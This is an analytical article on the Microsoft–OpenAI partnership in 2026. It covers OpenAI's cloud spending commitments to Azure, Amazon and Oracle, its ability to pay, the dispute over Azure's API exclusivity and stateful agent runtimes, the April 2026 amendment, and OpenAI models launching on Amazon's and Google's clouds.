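Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was reportedly $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI reportedly owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. The revenue figure is consistent with Microsoft's own remarks. The company's cloud revenue for the year was $214 billion, and Hood said that nearly 90% came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced models. That leaves somewhat more than $21 billion for OpenAI and its peers. The $6.0 billion was about what Microsoft billed OpenAI in an average quarter. A balance of that size is unsurprising for a fast-growing customer that pays after delivery, and it does not show that OpenAI was paying late.

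The pace has since risen. In the quarter to March 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue, so OpenAI contributed at most $8.3 billion. In the quarter to September, OpenAI contributed $10 billion, about 11% of the total, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising.

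At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take roughly six years to spend $250 billion. But the $10 billion includes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, which buys no computing. If that share were $2 billion a quarter, the commitment would last almost eight years. OpenAI's spending is also growing, and if it grew by 5% every quarter from $10 billion, OpenAI would reach $250 billion in a little over four years. OpenAI may also be working through its older Azure contracts first, in which case it has hardly started on the new one.

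### Amazon's contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, its first large cloud contract after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the contract by $100 billion over eight years (OpenAI, 2026). The expansion includes about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, across the current generation and a successor that Amazon expected to start delivering in 2027.

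The Amazon contracts total $138 billion, a little over half of the Azure commitment, but the public knows more about what OpenAI is buying from Amazon. The public terms of the enlargement include its length, the type of chip and the amount of power, and it averages $12.5 billion a year. For Azure, the public knows only the total and the phrase "Azure services", which could cover storage and databases as well as AI chips. Microsoft can presumably choose which data centres and chips to use, which suits Nadella's wish to avoid building for a single customer.

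The other contracts allow a guess at how much capacity the Azure commitment would buy. The yearly cost per gigawatt is about $6 billion in Amazon's enlargement and more than $13 billion in Oracle's 4.5-gigawatt contract. At those prices, $40 billion a year would pay for between three and six gigawatts. The comparison is loose, since Amazon's own chips cost it less than Nvidia's and neither supplier will deliver all its capacity at the start. For scale, Microsoft added about one gigawatt across its whole business in the spring quarter of 2026.

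### Why the totals differ

Published estimates of OpenAI's total commitments to its suppliers range from about $665 billion to more than $1 trillion. The cloud contracts with known prices add up to about $704 billion, near the bottom of that range. They are $250 billion for Azure, more than $300 billion for Oracle, $138 billion for Amazon and up to $15.9 billion for the first two CoreWeave contracts. The total was about $604 billion before OpenAI expanded its Amazon contract, so estimates depend heavily on when they were made.

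The higher totals usually include plans as well as contracts. Stargate's $500 billion was a target for investment in data centres, and adding it to the contracts gives about $1.2 trillion but counts the Oracle sites twice. OpenAI and the chipmakers announced their deals mostly in gigawatts, so converting them to dollars requires assuming a price per gigawatt. Estimates also cover different periods, and some treat "up to" in a contract as a promise to buy the maximum.

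### Can OpenAI pay?

On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, a JP Morgan analyst asked how the company judged whether young AI companies could fulfill contracts that were, in some cases, 20 times their current revenue. The argument that OpenAI can't fulfill its contracts has four premises: its bills will exceed its income, it is already losing money, investors will not cover the gap for as long as the contracts last, and suppliers will hold it to the terms.

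Oracle's contract averages more than $60 billion a year, the expansion of Amazon's contract adds $12.5 billion, and Azure would take $40 billion if spending stayed at its September 2026 pace, for a total of more than $112 billion a year. OpenAI's defenders reply that most of this falls due later, since the Oracle contract starts only in 2027, and that it should be compared with OpenAI's revenue at that time. That is fair, but the comparison then depends on revenue forecasts. OpenAI's rising payments to Microsoft show that it has kept buying so far, but not that revenue from its own customers is covering the cost.

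OpenAI's losses are better documented, at least for 2025. Microsoft recorded a $4.1 billion charge for its share of them in the quarter to September 2025, and Hood told analysts that the charge came entirely from OpenAI's losses. OpenAI's announcement gives two figures for Microsoft's stake, 27% and 32.5%, which imply that OpenAI lost roughly $13 billion to $15 billion in those three months. A loss that large leaves no surplus to pay larger bills, although an accounting loss can include non-cash items and a company that is building ahead of demand will lose money for a time.

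New funding has so far filled the gap. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion when it enlarged its contract, although $35 billion of that depended on conditions. Suppliers that also invest have a reason to keep OpenAI going, because some of the money comes back to them as sales. But even the full $50 billion would cover less than half a year of the three suppliers' average bills. OpenAI would have to keep raising sums of that size unless its revenue grew very quickly.

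The weakest premise is that suppliers will insist on the terms. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement three times in the fifteen months to April 2026. When OpenAI turned down a data-centre project in Texas, Microsoft took it over. A supplier with other customers waiting loses little by letting one buy less or later. This flexibility makes an outright default less likely, but it also supports much of the sceptics' case, because OpenAI would not be honouring a contract in full if it renegotiated it downwards. On the public evidence, a longer schedule or a smaller total is more likely than either full payment on time or collapse.

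### What a shortfall would mean for Microsoft

If OpenAI bought nothing more, Microsoft would lose more than a third of its backlog and about a tenth of its current revenue. The remaining backlog of around $420 billion would still be larger than the backlog before the commitment. Hood made a similar point in January 2026, when an analyst asked about Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI. She talked first about the other 55% of the backlog, then called OpenAI "a great partnership" without discussing its ability to pay.

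Microsoft's main protection is that it can use the equipment meant for OpenAI for other customers and its own products. Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft does not install chips and storage for a large contract until delivery is due, so it has time to check on the customer first. In July 2026 she said that if demand weakened, Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, its largest cost, and change the timing of much of its construction. Demand for Azure still exceeded supply then, so Microsoft could probably have resold any capacity OpenAI left unused.

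That protection is weakest when Microsoft would most need it. OpenAI is most likely to run short of money if demand for AI disappoints generally, and then other customers would want less capacity too. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would also lose value along with the contract. Nadella seemed to have such a downturn in mind on the July call, when he said that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic. Microsoft would find it harder to cut back on buildings than on chips. At the end of June 2026 it had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres and with terms of up to 20 years, though some were conditional.

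## Azure's exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API, and its end in April 2026

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025 but kept API exclusivity, so Amazon still could not sell its customers ordinary API access to OpenAI's leading models. That restriction lasted another six months, and the companies disputed what counted as API access for the last two.

### What stayed exclusive after October 2025

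The October agreement let OpenAI develop some products jointly with other companies. OpenAI announced that any API products among them would run only on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. Neither company published a definition of an API product. The term clearly covers a service that lets an insurer's software send questions to an OpenAI model, and presumably excludes ChatGPT, which people use directly.

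The agreement exempted US national security customers, who could use the API on any cloud. OpenAI also gained the right to release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Azure's exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API had no fixed end date. It was to last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and an independent panel of experts agreed.

### Stateless calls and stateful agents

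In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI described Azure as the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, a word that was not in the October announcement. A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests. An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and a stateful runtime keeps the agent's memory, tools and permissions from one step to the next.

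Suppose a homeowner makes an insurance claim for a burst pipe. Using a stateless API, the insurer's software sends the homeowner's letter to the model and asks for the date and cause of the damage. It then sends those facts back with the text of the policy and asks whether the policy covers the damage. Finally, it sends everything so far and asks for a reply to the homeowner. The model retains nothing between requests, so the insurer's programmers have to store the file, resend the relevant parts each time and plan for requests that fail.

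With a stateful runtime, the insurer gives the claim to an agent once. The runtime stores the letter, the policy and the finding that the policy covers the damage, along with a rule that an employee must approve any payment above $5,000. When a repair estimate for $8,000 arrives four days later, the agent resumes from the stored file, asks an employee for approval and then writes to the homeowner. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) presented this as saving developers the work of building the storage and error handling.

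The boundary is hard to draw because the model inside the agent is still stateless. Tom's Hardware explained that a chatbot only appears to remember a conversation, since the model processes the whole exchange again with each new question. Similarly, at every step of an agent's work, the runtime sends the model a new request containing the relevant parts of the stored file. Both versions of the insurance claim could therefore involve the same three requests, containing the same text, and differ only in whose software stores the file between requests. An agent with a single step would be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary API call.

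### The Amazon partnership of February 2026

OpenAI and Amazon announced their partnership on the same day as the joint statement. Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion later if certain conditions were met. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the $35 billion might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The companies were still negotiating then, and they have kept the final conditions secret. Amazon redacted the milestone in its securities filing, but GeekWire found that meeting it could require Amazon to invest the money on five business days' notice.

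Along with the investment and a large purchase of Amazon's compute, the companies agreed on two products for business customers. They would jointly build a stateful runtime and offer it through Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from many developers. AWS would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

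In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that none of this changed the October terms. They wrote that any stateless API calls resulting from the work with Amazon would run on Azure, and that Azure would continue to host Frontier.

The joint statement's promise to host Frontier on Azure is hard to reconcile with Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft*, which reported that Bedrock would run the models for customers who bought Frontier from Amazon, and Azure would run them for those who bought it from OpenAI. Axios had first written that Microsoft would serve both groups, then corrected its story. Both accounts can be true if the promise covered only OpenAI's own sales, but the joint statement contains no such limit.

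### Did the partnership break the contract?

The case that it did runs as follows:

1. Any API product that OpenAI develops with another company must run on Azure.
2. OpenAI was developing the runtime with Amazon.
3. The runtime is an API product, because developers use it to build software that calls OpenAI's models.
4. The runtime's calls to those models would run on Amazon's machines.

OpenAI's announcements establish Amazon's part in the work and the rule about Azure, and there is also good evidence about which machines the runtime would use. OpenAI wrote that it would run "natively" in Bedrock and that it was buying Amazon's chips partly to support it. Microsoft would have been satisfied if Amazon had stored the agent's memory and sent each model call to Azure. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* took the joint statement to mean that Azure would host any stateless calls arising from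 the collaboration. But many customers wanted the models on AWS because their data was there, and sending that data to Azure at every step would have removed much of the benefit.

The main dispute is over whether the runtime is an API product. OpenAI's defenders can cite the same October terms, which allowed non-API products on any cloud. They can argue that the insurer is buying a managed system with memory and permissions, and that the model calls inside it are components the insurer never handles. ChatGPT also calls a model each time a user sends a message. If internal calls made something an API product, nearly everything OpenAI sells would be one, and the permission to run non-API products elsewhere would cover almost nothing. The defenders can also point to a statement Microsoft signed, in which it limited its right to "stateless" APIs and wrote that collaborations like the one with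 Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements".

Microsoft could reasonably object to the comparison with ChatGPT, because people use ChatGPT as a finished product, whereas developers build their own software on the runtime, as they do on an API. If they could set up an agent to answer one question and stop, Amazon would in effect be selling API access. According to the news aggregator Particle News, a person familiar with OpenAI's position denied to the Financial Times that the arrangement offered a back door to the stateless models. Amazon evidently saw the risk, since it reportedly told staff to avoid certain wording when describing the runtime.

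The published wording somewhat favored OpenAI on the runtime, because "stateless" must exclude something, most obviously a jointly built system for keeping an agent's state. OpenAI's position on Frontier was more awkward. The October terms probably allowed Frontier on any cloud as a non-API product, but OpenAI had since said in a joint blog post with Microsoft that Azure would host it. That post may not bind either company, and a court would have looked to the contract itself, which outsiders have not seen.

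### The threatened lawsuit and the April memo

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. According to Tanna's summary, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, Microsoft executives thought that offering Frontier through AWS would violate the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it." Reuters could not verify the report, and the companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier launched on AWS.

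The threat was conditional because Amazon had not yet released the runtime, and so had not hosted any of the disputed calls for customers. Microsoft also had reason to avoid court, since regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining its cloud licensing. A source suggested to the Financial Times that this scrutiny might make Microsoft hesitate. A suit to stop a rival cloud from selling a popular product would have given those regulators a clear example of Microsoft trying to restrict competition.

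In an internal memo that April, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Bedrock. She described demand since the Amazon partnership as "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*.

Dresser's complaint concerned customers, whereas Altman and Friar's reported remarks in 2024 concerned compute. Her memo was meant to rally staff, and the passages that Axios published gave no sales figures, but her central point is plausible because even companies that kept their data on AWS had to send their API requests to Azure. Exclusivity also helped Microsoft win business from Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, which had turned to Microsoft for AI services because no other cloud offered OpenAI's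 models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere*.

### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Microsoft agreed to an amendment that removed the disputed restriction. Foley noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) that Microsoft did not sue. The company published a summary of the new terms but not the amendment itself.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". The summary doesn't tie this title to any share of OpenAI's spending or computing, so the title's practical meaning comes from the promise about shipping products and from OpenAI's separate commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI used similar wording in 2016, when it made Azure its primary platform but remained free to take work to Google.

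OpenAI's products will "ship first" on Azure. The companies have not said how long Azure's lead must be, so even an hour would satisfy the published wording. It is also unclear whether a limited preview counts as shipping, whether each new version of a model is a new product, and whether the promise covers products that OpenAI builds with another cloud company.

There is an exception if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This wording is odd, because a company that cannot do something need not choose not to. Read literally, it requires both conditions, so the exception would not apply if Microsoft were able to support a new product but declined to. Microsoft could then veto the product, because OpenAI could not ship it anywhere else before it shipped on Azure. Foley paraphrased the exception as "unable or unwilling", and The Next Web replaced "and" with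 "or". With "or", a refusal by Microsoft would free OpenAI to launch elsewhere. This fits much better with the rest of the amendment, so the published "and" is probably a slip, though the contract may be worded differently.

The amendment lets OpenAI serve all its products to customers on any cloud. This ended Azure's access exclusivity, so OpenAI could sell stateless and stateful products in the same places. Foley thought Microsoft seemed to be approving what was already happening. That is a fair description of OpenAI's compute purchases and the plan to distribute Frontier, but ordinary API access to OpenAI's leading models through Bedrock was new.

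Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032, so it can keep building them into Copilot and selling them on Azure. But the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can grant similar rights to others. Another cloud company presumably needs a licence to run OpenAI's models on its own machines. If so, permission to sell on any cloud would have been of little use without this change.

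Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue, reportedly 20%, through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. Under the October terms, those payments would have ended when the expert panel verified AGI. They now continue regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, which protects Microsoft if AGI is declared early.

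The revenue share also softens the loss of exclusivity for Microsoft. In February the companies wrote that the share had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If it still does, Microsoft gets $20 of every $100 OpenAI receives from sales through Amazon, until the payments reach the cap.

In late July 2026, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". The article gives no date for the agreement, and the terms it lists all match those of April, with a non-exclusive licence to 2032, first shipment on Azure and capped payments through 2030. No other outlet appears to have reported an amendment in July, so the article is almost certainly a late account of the April one.

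### OpenAI's products on Amazon's and Google's clouds

On 28 April, the day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) announced limited previews of its models, including GPT-5.5, and its coding agent, Codex, on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Amazon also introduced the stateful runtime in limited preview as Bedrock Managed Agents. According to Amazon (2026), all the model inference for these agents runs on Bedrock. Microsoft had objected to this arrangement, but the amended contract allowed it.

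Managed Agents also tests the promise to ship first on Azure, because a product built around Amazon's infrastructure cannot have launched on Azure in the same form. Either the promise does not cover products that OpenAI develops with another cloud company, Microsoft made an exception, or the companies count a similar Azure service as the earlier launch.

GPT-5.5 and Codex became generally available on Bedrock in June. The GPT-5.6 models followed in July, and GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, followed on 8 September. Amazon charged the same prices as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 models and let customers count the cost towards their existing AWS spending commitments. This removes much of the obstacle Dresser had described, because a company with an unspent AWS commitment can use it on OpenAI's models without moving its data or signing another large contract.

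In December, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. It gave no figures, and fast growth is easier when starting from zero. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that, as of October, neither OpenAI nor Amazon had quantified the extra business.

Google's cloud followed on 21 October with a private preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Pogorelec's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reported that customers in the preview can also connect Codex to the models on Google's platform. Google admits customers by invitation and lets them use the preview only for development and internal testing, not in their own products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Fried reported that general availability would come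 within weeks, but there was no sign of it by early December.

| OpenAI product | Amazon's cloud | Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Generally available since September 2026 | Private preview since October 2026 |
| Codex | Generally available since June 2026 | Private preview since October 2026 |
| Specialised cybersecurity models | Available to eligible customers since August 2026 | Not in the announced preview |
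| ChatGPT Enterprise | On sale through AWS Marketplace since November 2026 | Not in the announced preview |
| Managed Agents | Public preview | Not offered |
| Frontier | Amazon has exclusive third-party distribution rights | Not offered |

The entry for ChatGPT Enterprise concerns where companies can buy the product, and a sale through Amazon's marketplace does not mean ChatGPT runs on Amazon's servers.

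Managed Agents is the clearest case of a product available on only one cloud, Amazon's. Customers can buy Frontier from OpenAI, with Azure as the host, but Amazon's rights prevent Google and, under the February wording, any other cloud company from reselling it. Amazon may not have begun selling Frontier, since its dated list of OpenAI launches from April to September 2026 does not include it.
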